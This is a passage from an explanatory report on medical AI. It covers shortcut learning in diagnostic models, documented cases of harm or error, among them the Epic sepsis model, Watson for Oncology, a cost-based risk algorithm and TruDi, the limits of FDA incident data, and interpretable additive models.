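A real model would probably combine the drain with some signs of disease, so it would miss only some of these patients. But these patients most need the diagnosis, since anyone with a drain has already been diagnosed. Testing on held-back patients shows whether a model has merely memorised its training images, but it can't show whether the model relies on a clue that the training and test images share.

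Finding a clue in the data does not prove that a model uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which a model may or may not use, from a shortcut, which it relies on. To tell them apart, researchers can change the clue without changing the patient's anatomy and check whether the output changes.

### Recognising the hospital

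In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether pneumonia models still work at hospitals that did not supply their training data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and an Indiana hospital network.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

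The researchers trained one model on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH images. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images in the pool, and NIH supplied 80% of the images without pneumonia. Labeling every Mount Sinai X-ray as pneumonia and every NIH X-ray as healthy would therefore often be correct, even without examining the lungs. On the test images, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

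The model scored 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals together, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana. It also scored lower within each hospital, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH, because information about the hospital doesn't help rank patients who all come from the same one.

A second network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that staff place beside the patient to mark left or right. Most regions of an NIH image were also enough alone to identify the hospital, so removing the tokens would not have solved the problem.

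Zech and colleagues then built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how many of the cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
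| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model scored higher in the developers' own test when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the disease, but in Indiana it scored highest when the hospital did not predict the disease at all.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which could have had several causes. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, all from outpatients, and the three sources labelled their images differently. The pooled model also scored higher in Indiana than models trained on one hospital alone (0.725 and 0.756), though 39 cases are too few to be sure of the difference. The shortcut's main effect may have been to make the model's test result far too optimistic, with less harm to the model itself.

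Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one set of images with the colours inverted. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% versus 33%), so a model could use the make of scanner as a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the inverted colours only when they checked the images by hand.

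### Ink on the skin and letters on the X-ray

Zech and colleagues inferred the shortcut from patterns of accuracy. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) instead directly varied a suspected clue, the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. It tested a skin cancer model already approved for sale in Europe on 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, each photographed with and without the ink.

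Ink around the moles lowered the model's specificity from 84% to 46%, raising the number of false alarms among the 107 moles from about 17 to about 58. The moles had not changed, so the ink is the only plausible cause. Cropping the ink out of the photographs reduced the false alarms to about three. That is fewer than in the unmarked photographs, so other things around the mole may have misled the model too.

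The researchers suggest that melanomas in the training data had ink beside them more often than harmless moles did. This is plausible, since surgeons mark lesions they intend to remove, but it is a guess. The model caught all 23 melanomas when they had ink beside them and 22 when they did not, so the error was in the safer direction. It would probably lead to unnecessary referrals and biopsies rather than missed melanomas.

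Early in the pandemic, many teams reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models the same way. The positive images all came from a collection of 408 X-rays that volunteers had taken from scientific papers and websites, and the negative images all came from the NIH. So any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the disease perfectly.

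The models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. The researchers also trained models on a second dataset, whose positive and negative images came from the same Spanish region. They expected these models to be better, but they did just as badly on X-rays from elsewhere. Using simpler models didn't help either.

Heat maps of these models often highlighted the left and right markers and the image edges. To test whether the markers affected predictions, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose about a million-fold. Almost none of 1,000 random swaps of equally sized patches had as large an effect. This test used only one pair of images, but it shows that a marker could outweigh the rest of the image.

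The models did rely partly on signs of COVID-19. When the researchers trained an image generator to turn negative X-rays into positive ones, it both changed the markers and clouded the lungs as a radiologist would expect. They concluded that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of the models' performance.

The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. In a university news report (Allen School, 2021), DeGrave said that clinical use of these models was probably "rare or nonexistent". Several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

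### Notes that give the answer away

Hospital staff record their plans as well as past events. Consequently, if a model is used on the day of an operation to predict whether the patient will go home the next day, and a note says "anticipate discharge tomorrow", the model can repeat the surgeon's decision without assessing the patient's recovery. Researchers call this temporal leakage, meaning that the input contains information from after the moment of prediction, or signs of a decision that the model should treat as not yet made.

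In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) studied 1,956 stays for planned spine surgery at one American hospital. In 438 of them, the patient went home the day after the operation. The researchers filtered the notes by date and time, then trained BioClinicalBERT, a language model pretrained on medical text, to predict these early discharges. They used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to an output. Despite the filter, the words "discharge" and "dc" were consistently among the largest contributors.

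The filter may even have strengthened this clue. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the researchers kept notes from the day of surgery, which was also the day before discharge. For everyone else, they removed notes from the day before discharge onwards. Mentions of an imminent discharge would therefore appear mainly in the first group's notes. A hospital couldn't apply this filter in live use, because it would not yet know when each patient would leave.

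Cho and colleagues then hid the revealing words in the training notes and retrained the model. Its probabilities became more cautious and closer to actual discharge rates, but it missed more of the early discharges and was not consistently better at ranking patients. Much of the evidence is qualitative, and the researchers accept that some of the hidden words reflected legitimate planning.

Whether such a word counts as wrong evidence depends on how the prediction is used. A manager who needs to know how many beds will be free tomorrow can reasonably rely on the surgeon's plan. But the same prediction would be misleading as independent evidence that a patient is fit to go home. In an earlier paper on the same task, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), the group warns that removing discharge summaries and obvious words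 misses less direct clues, which vary between clinicians and hospitals.

### Patients whom the average hides

Suppose a test detects a disease in 93% of 900 sick patients in one group and 60% of 100 sick patients in another. Its overall sensitivity is about 90%, which looks good, but sick patients in the smaller group have a 40% chance of a false all-clear. Nobody will know this unless somebody reports the groups separately.

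Chest X-ray models have shown gaps of this kind. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) describe earlier work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, whose models wrongly labeled Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients. The models had seen only the X-rays, and Gichoya and colleagues say that a shortage of training images from the affected groups could not fully explain the racial gaps.

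Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally believe to be impossible. On data from other institutions, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

The researchers then tried to explain how the networks predicted race. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached only about 0.65. In most cases, the networks performed nearly as well with one ninth of an X-ray, and they still succeeded after filtering had removed all anatomy that a person could recognise. The researchers could not identify the feature that revealed race.

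*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for ultrasound videos of the heart. Models predicted age and sex well across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The race predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. An unmeasured characteristic of this kind could also account for the X-ray results, although the obvious candidates explain little of them.

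The success of these networks means that leaving race out of the data won't reliably prevent a model from using it. But they were trained to predict race, so their success does not prove that a diagnostic model uses it. If doctors had diagnosed a disease less often in one group, a model could learn to give that group lower scores. The choice of label can also disadvantage a group, for example when developers use healthcare costs to measure illness.

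Outsiders often cannot check for hidden gaps. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the FDA's public documents on 903 AI devices and found a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Only 145 of these studies (29%) included information by sex, and 117 (23%) by age. The makers may have given the FDA more detail than it published.

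People think to check a model's accuracy by race, sex and age, but a model can also do poorly on a group defined in purely medical terms. In the pneumothorax example, that group is patients without a drain, and a developer would find it only by sorting the images by whether the patient had a drain.

### Foundation models

Most of these studies tested networks trained for a particular task. Many developers now start with a foundation model, which has learned general patterns from a large collection of images or text, and adapt it to diagnose a particular condition. Training data from a wider range of hospitals and patients might make the model less dependent on one site's quirks. But the developer may still adapt it using X-rays that often show chest drains, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) warns that adding more data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts.

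Recent work gives good reason to think the problem remains. According to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, foundation models for chest X-rays can encode patients' demographic characteristics and perform differently across groups. The review cautions that a model can encode a clue without relying on it. Researchers may be able to identify the scanner or the patient's sex from a model's internal numbers even if that information never affects the diagnosis. The review also finds that retraining more of a foundation model does not necessarily make it more prone to shortcuts, because that depends on which information the adaptation encourages it to keep.

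The chest drain is still a standard test case. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies it in RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays, using a public collection of 224,316 images. The researchers extract 12,288 features from the model and keep the 120 that best separate pneumothorax images from others. They then ask a language model which of these look spurious, so nobody has to name the shortcut in advance. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) studies the same kind of problem in a model that links medical images with text.

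The discharge study is more direct evidence, because BioClinicalBERT had learned from a large body of medical text and still came to depend on "dc" after adaptation. But the model is old and small by current standards, and results from one hospital's spine patients can't show how often newer models fail this way. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes shortcuts in medical AI as established, but how they work inside the models as unknown.

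### What a test at another hospital can reveal

External validation means testing a model on patients from places or times not represented in its training data. It works well for detecting reliance on clues specific to one site, such as a metal token or a style of lettering. A model that relies on one hospital's tokens will be less accurate at a hospital that uses different ones. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't identify the cause, though, because the new patients may be harder to diagnose.

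Testing a model at other hospitals is a poor way to detect reliance on clues that hospitals share. Doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a model that detects drains could pass at many hospitals. Zech and colleagues warned that models exploiting common medical practice "may even generalize well" and still have little clinical use. A similar concern applies to a well-known pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective, apparently because asthmatic patients got more intensive care. Staff at other hospitals also write "dc" in their notes, so the discharge model might score just as well there.

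DeGrave and colleagues found this limit in their own results. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at those that supplied the training data, so some of the performance that remained in external testing could have come from shortcuts. Gichoya and colleagues' results raise the same possibility for race.

External validation, in which a model is tested at a new hospital, can expose a subgroup on which the model performs poorly if the testers include enough patients from that subgroup and report their results separately. Otherwise, a good average can hide the poor performance. For pneumothorax, the useful test would use X-rays taken before treatment, at either the original hospital or a new one.

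For shared clues, someone has to investigate what the model used. DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps to identify possible clues, then confirmed one by swapping markers in the images. The swap required permission to run the model on altered images, but no understanding of its weights. A regulator could therefore ask for the same test on an opaque model, provided someone had identified the right feature to alter.

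Developers can also check the data for shortcuts before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that were built to detect particular image differences, such as sharpness or contrast, and tested on COVID-19 datasets. If such a network could separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contained that shortcut. COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, contained both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts, while three datasets curated by medical professionals contained neither. But a clean result covers only the differences tested, so a network that checks for sharpness would not detect a chest drain.

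## Documented harm from opaque models in use

The experiments on shortcuts mostly used stored X-rays and notes, so a wrong answer could not hurt anyone. Hospitals have also used clinical AI on real patients for years. Some of it has performed badly, but it is much harder to tell who was harmed as a result.

The evidence comes in four kinds, which differ in how directly they connect a model's output to an injured patient:

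- Attributed injury: a patient came to harm, and an investigation traced the harm to the output.
- Reported injury: a patient came to harm while the software was in use, but nobody has established that the output was the cause.
- Population harm: researchers measured worse care across a group, usually without knowing which individuals would have done better.
- Audited error: somebody documented wrong outputs but has no data on what happened to the patients.

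This scale ranks cases by how much has been proved about individual patients. A lower-ranked case can still be more convincing, since a careful measurement across thousands of patients may be better evidence than an accusation in a lawsuit.

### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records systems to many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis early, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model calculates a score from the patient's record every 15 minutes and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold.

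In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). With the threshold at 6, the model caught 843 of these cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed 1,709. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only about one in eight involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

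Even a correct alert is useful only if doctors haven't already acted. The model's alerts might have helped 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of the sepsis cases. The model also flagged more than 6,000 patients who did not have sepsis.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Results also varied a lot between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for the model's first version from 0.47,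 slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

The Michigan study audited the model's mistakes but did not measure whether they delayed any patient's treatment or caused any deaths. The system was assistive, since nurses and doctors received the alerts and decided what to do. Staff could dismiss false alarms, but their review could not catch patients the model missed, because those patients triggered no alert.

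*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the sepsis model as a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each fact about the patient by a fixed weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability. A statistician with the formula could have followed it, but hospitals had trouble scrutinising the model because it was proprietary.

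The model used antibiotics as a predictor, a likely weakness that reading the formula would have exposed. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the score could simply reflect the doctor's suspicion, much as the discharge model reflected the surgeon's plan. But a hospital could have discovered without the formula that the model missed two thirds of cases, by comparing its alerts with its diagnoses at any time. The three-year gap between the model's release and the Michigan study was probably due more to a lack of local testing than to opacity.

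#### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. The many trees make it harder to follow than a single formula, but it is also more accurate. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, after setting each version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

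| | Version 1 in the 2021 study | Version 1 at four health systems | Version 2 at four health systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 60% (set by the researchers) | 60% (set by the researchers) |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The improvement shows that a less readable model can be safer than a readable one that performs badly. The extra complexity may not have caused the improvement, because Epic also changed other things, including how it defined sepsis for training.

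The second version still has problems that these figures only partly show. It gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count has come back, so the researchers excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%. The threshold that caught 60% also varied between hospitals, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could have far more missed cases or false alarms than it expected.

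The alerts may also have made the model look better than it was. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt doctors to do both. Wong and colleagues were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates did not change after the switch. They did not study deaths or other outcomes, so the newer evidence is still only a check of the model's outputs.

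By August 2025, according to Epic's figures, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

### IBM's Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments to cancer doctors. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on slides that IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer had presented in June and July 2017. According to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, IBM's medical specialists and customers had identified "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" while the company was promoting the product worldwide.

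Gizmodo described one example from the slides, a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy together with bevacizumab, a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. A spokesperson for Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer centre that helped train Watson, believed the recommendation was part of testing and not advice about a real patient.

According to Fortune (2018), the report blamed the system's training, in which IBM researchers and Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors had used hypothetical cases instead of real patient data. Hypothetical cases show which treatment the people who wrote them thought was right, but not how a patient fared on it. Healthcare Dive reported that IBM had insisted the advice relied on real patient data. The company called STAT's account inaccurate and out of date, and said that doctors could now use the system for 13 cancers.

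No patients seem to have been hurt, though the accounts differ in how much they claim. Fortune wrote that no patients were harmed. Healthcare Dive, citing STAT, wrote that no patients died, which doesn't rule out that a patient received worse treatment and survived. The slides show bad recommendations but not patient outcomes, so Watson is also a case of error found by audit.

An oncologist had to accept each recommendation before it reached a patient, and in this case oncologists seem to have actually reviewed them. They knew how to treat the cancers in question and could see that some of the advice was wrong without knowing how Watson had reached it. One doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM so bluntly. Other buyers did not learn of the errors because the slides were internal, not because the model was hard to understand. Disclosing that the training cases were hypothetical would have warned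 hospitals about the whole product, while explaining one recommendation would have concerned only one patient.

### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that one widely used product gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.

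The bias came from the label, the quantity that the software learned to predict. The programme was for seriously ill people, but illness is difficult to express as a single number, so the developers used healthcare costs as a stand-in. Costs tend to rise with illness because sick people usually need more care. But Black patients in the United States have less access to care, and health systems spend less on them than on white patients with the same needs.

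Suppose two patients have the same heart failure and diabetes. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments, and his care costs $7,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly will give the second patient a lower score. That score is correct by the developers' standard, but it will direct extra help away from the patient who already gets too little care.

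At the score that automatically qualified patients for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those getting the help from 17.7% to 46.5%, based on a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients.

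The correction was fairly simple. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the maker to retrain the software on a measure that combined health with cost. This reduced the bias by 84%, as measured by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score.

This is the clearest case here of harm to a population. The researchers had both the scores and the health records, so they could show that patients with equal needs had unequal access to the programme. They did not follow the excluded patients to see how many became sicker or died, so the evidence of injury is weaker than the evidence of unequal access.

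Patients with the highest scores qualified automatically, and the health system asked doctors to consider a larger group with somewhat lower scores. Doctors could add patients from that group, but nothing prompted them to consider sick patients whose scores were lower still.

Explanations of individual scores would probably not have revealed the fault. They might have listed previous spending, diagnoses and drugs, which all look like sensible reasons to offer someone help. An ordinary accuracy test could also have missed it, because the software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with a different measure of health. To do this, they needed to know what the software was trained to predict and to have the scores and records of the same patients, which outsiders can rarely get for a commercial product. Secrecy may well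 have delayed the discovery, but the main obstacle was not the kind of opacity found in neural networks, which explanation methods try to reduce.

### The TruDi surgical navigation system

TruDi guides surgery by showing ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. In 2021 its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. According to Acclarent, the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

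Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, cites seven malfunctions and one injury reported to the FDA during the roughly three years TruDi was sold without AI, and at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events reported after AI was added. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in operations where the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. Spinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain.

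Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had her operation on 23 June 2022, according to the AI Incident Database (2026), and alleges that TruDi misdirected her surgeon. Donna Fernihough, who had hers in May 2023, alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury. Both suits were ongoing when Reuters published its report.

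The rise from eight reports to at least 100 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the AI was responsible. The later period was longer, and without the number of operations nobody can calculate how often the system failed. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on both stroke patients, so the two cases may share causes other than the software. It is also unclear whether the machine learning affects the displayed position of the instruments, because identifying anatomy and plotting a path may be separate from tracking an instrument's tip.

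These are therefore reported injuries. A surgeon was in control each time, but surgeons use navigation because they cannot directly see everything near the instrument, so a wrong display could mislead the person meant to catch the error. An explanation during the operation would have been of limited use. Afterwards, investigators could learn more from a recording of the scan, the software's anatomical labels and the position shown on the screen, which would let them check whether the display was wrong and which component had caused the error. Court orders keep some of the relevant records from the public, so outsiders cannot yet judge how far the model's opacity is an obstacle.

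### What FDA reports and recalls show

The TruDi case became known partly through MAUDE, the FDA's database of reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Researchers have searched MAUDE for AI devices in general and found it a poor guide to their safety.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports for a sample of 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023: 857 of malfunctions, 84 of injuries and two of deaths. Both reports of a death concerned a patient who had used a blood glucose meter, and either described the death as unrelated to the device or gave no indication that the device was involved.

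More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. Most were about the glucose meter or a laboratory instrument that identifies bacteria and other microorganisms. Those two products may have more reports because more people use them or because their makers report more diligently, so they are not necessarily the most dangerous. A product with few reports can also have a serious fault. A remote monitoring platform had only two reports, both of a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

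Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices from the FDA's AI list, which then had 1,357 entries. At least 115 of the reports mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The rest could involve anything from a broken part to a user's mistake, so the total is not a count of AI errors.

Recalls are somewhat more informative, because a company has to acknowledge a problem. A recall doesn't always take the product off the market, though, and can mean a repair or a software update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%). Those 60 devices had 182 recall events, and the paper attributed 109 of these to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the events came within a year of the device's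 clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices that the FDA had cleared by the same route.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports recalls for 43 of 903 devices (4.8%). The most common problems among the recalled devices were in how people used them (12 devices), the software (11) and the output (10). Companies had recalled 12% of the devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2% of software-only devices. Many recalls may therefore have nothing to do with the learned model.

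In both studies, devices with less evidence before sale were recalled more often. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjusting for the type of company, the specialty and the year of clearance. Ren and colleagues' adjusted estimate for devices with missing study information was smaller and too uncertain to rule out the possibility of no difference. Neither study can show that better trials would have prevented the recalls, because companies that run trials may also be more careful in other ways.

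AI devices do not seem to fail more often than other devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse events for 5.2% of them and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for devices without AI. They might be safer, since much of this software only helps a specialist read an image, but a wrong probability is also harder to notice than a broken hip implant. The FDA cleared most AI devices as substantially equivalent to an existing product, a route that does not require a trial in patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that most therefore have no prospective data on patient outcomes. Without such data, researchers have little to measure harm against.

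### Why reports rarely identify the model as the cause

To attribute an injury to a model, an investigator has to answer several questions, and a case can fail at any of them.

1. Did the device contribute to the injury at all? Many seriously ill people use medical devices, and some of them die for unrelated reasons, like the two users of the glucose meter.
2. If it did, was the fault in the model, another component or a person? In January 2019 a hospital patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, a service that uses CT scans to estimate blood flow in the heart's arteries. The patient later had serious chest pain, and doctors found that the result had been a false negative. HeartFlow's investigation traced the error to one of its analysts and not to the software.
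3. Was the output wrong in a way that counts as a malfunction? Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. That should happen to one in five such patients even if the model is working perfectly.
4. Would a correct output have changed what happened? The doctor might have ignored it, or the treatment might have come too late.

A database of individual incidents will miss a fault that appears only in the aggregate, a problem that seldom arises with ordinary devices. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns an 80% probability of disease to each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom have it. The model is clearly unreliable, but nobody could tell from any one patient. Such a database would also miss the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found, because no single patient's low score would have looked like an accident worth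 reporting.

HeartFlow's case comes closest to the top of the scale because someone investigated a wrong result and named a cause. However, the maker did the investigation itself and attributed the error to a person. Babic and colleagues suggest independent investigations of deaths and serious injuries. Medtronic's heart monitors show the need for them. The FDA received at least 16 reports that the AI-assisted monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16, found only one missed event and concluded that no patient came to harm. It attributed some of the other incidents to the way data was displayed but declined to explain each one fully, and outsiders can't check whether it is right.

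Interpretability could help most with finding the source of an error, since a faithful explanation can show whether the model went wrong or someone entered or interpreted the data badly. But investigators often lack much more basic facts. In Babic and colleagues' sample, every report lacked the location of the event, 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. Explanation methods can't supply a missing date or the answers a user won't give the manufacturer.

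The FDA also has fewer specialists to follow up. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA device unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A health department spokesperson said that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other products and continues to recruit.

Some failures are never reported. Doctors may ignore a useless alert system, and nobody thinks of that as a malfunction. Hospitals could have tolerated thousands of false sepsis alarms without anyone filing a report about a single patient.

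### Harm when no clinician sees the output

A professional was between the software and the patient in all of these cases except home use of the glucose meter. The published injuries most directly linked to unsupervised AI advice involve chatbots.

In 2025, doctors at the University of Washington described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent about three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. In 2024, doctors in Switzerland described a man who delayed treatment for a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain, after ChatGPT wrongly assessed his symptoms.

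Blood tests left little doubt about the bromide poisoning, but the chatbot's part in it is less certain because the doctors never saw the man's conversation. When they asked a version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, though the man may have asked a different question. The link between the chatbot's output and the injury is still unusually plausible for a reported case. The missing conversation hindered the doctors more than the model's opacity did. Asking the chatbot for its reasons might not have protected the man, since bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. He needed the chatbot, or a person, to ask what he planned to do with it. Case reports also can't show how often such injuries happen, because doctors publish the striking ones and nobody counts the rest.

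None of the cases described here is a confirmed injury from a fully autonomous diagnostic device, but this is weak evidence that such devices are safe. The studies of reports and recalls do not separate autonomous devices from assistive ones. Babic and colleagues also included only devices that the FDA had cleared as equivalent to existing products, which excludes the original IDx-DR because the FDA authorised it as a new type of device. Since few patients have had autonomous screening, even a fairly high rate of injury would have produced few cases so far.

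A serious miss might also leave no trace in these records. The FDA authorised IDx-DR knowing that it had missed about one in eight people with the disease in its trial. Another missed patient is consistent with the performance stated on its label, so the clinic has no malfunction to report. If the patient's sight gets worse, they and their doctor may blame the diabetes without suspecting that the system misread the photograph. Someone would have to audit the negative results to find the error before anyone could try to explain it.

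## Models whose reasoning can be read directly

Some models are simple enough that people can read every step from input to output. They don't need a separate explanation, which might not be faithful to the model. Doctors can also check these models for mistakes before any patient depends on them, which is especially useful for an autonomous system.

### One curve per input

A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

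g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Suppose y is 1 if a pneumonia patient dies and 0 if the patient survives, so the expected value E[y] is the probability of death. The constant b₀ sets the starting point, and each curve f gives the amount that one input, such as age, adds or subtracts. The function g converts the probability to the scale on which these amounts are added. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is usually the log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of death divided by the probability of survival. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

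In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted such models to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to log odds of about −2.2. In their model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35 to the log odds, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If nothing else about the patient raises or lowers the risk, the total is −0.85, which converts to a 30% chance of death. A doctor can check this sum by hand and see that the fever counted for more than the age. These are the actual amounts the model adds to make its prediction, whereas Shapley values only estimate what each input contributed to an opaque model's output.

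A doctor reads a curve by finding the patient's value on the horizontal axis and the amount it adds on the vertical axis. The age curve is flat until 50, climbs steeply between 66 and 90, and seems to drop after 100. Few patients were that old, so the error bars there are wide and the drop is probably noise. The heart rate curve had a strange shape, which led the researchers to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

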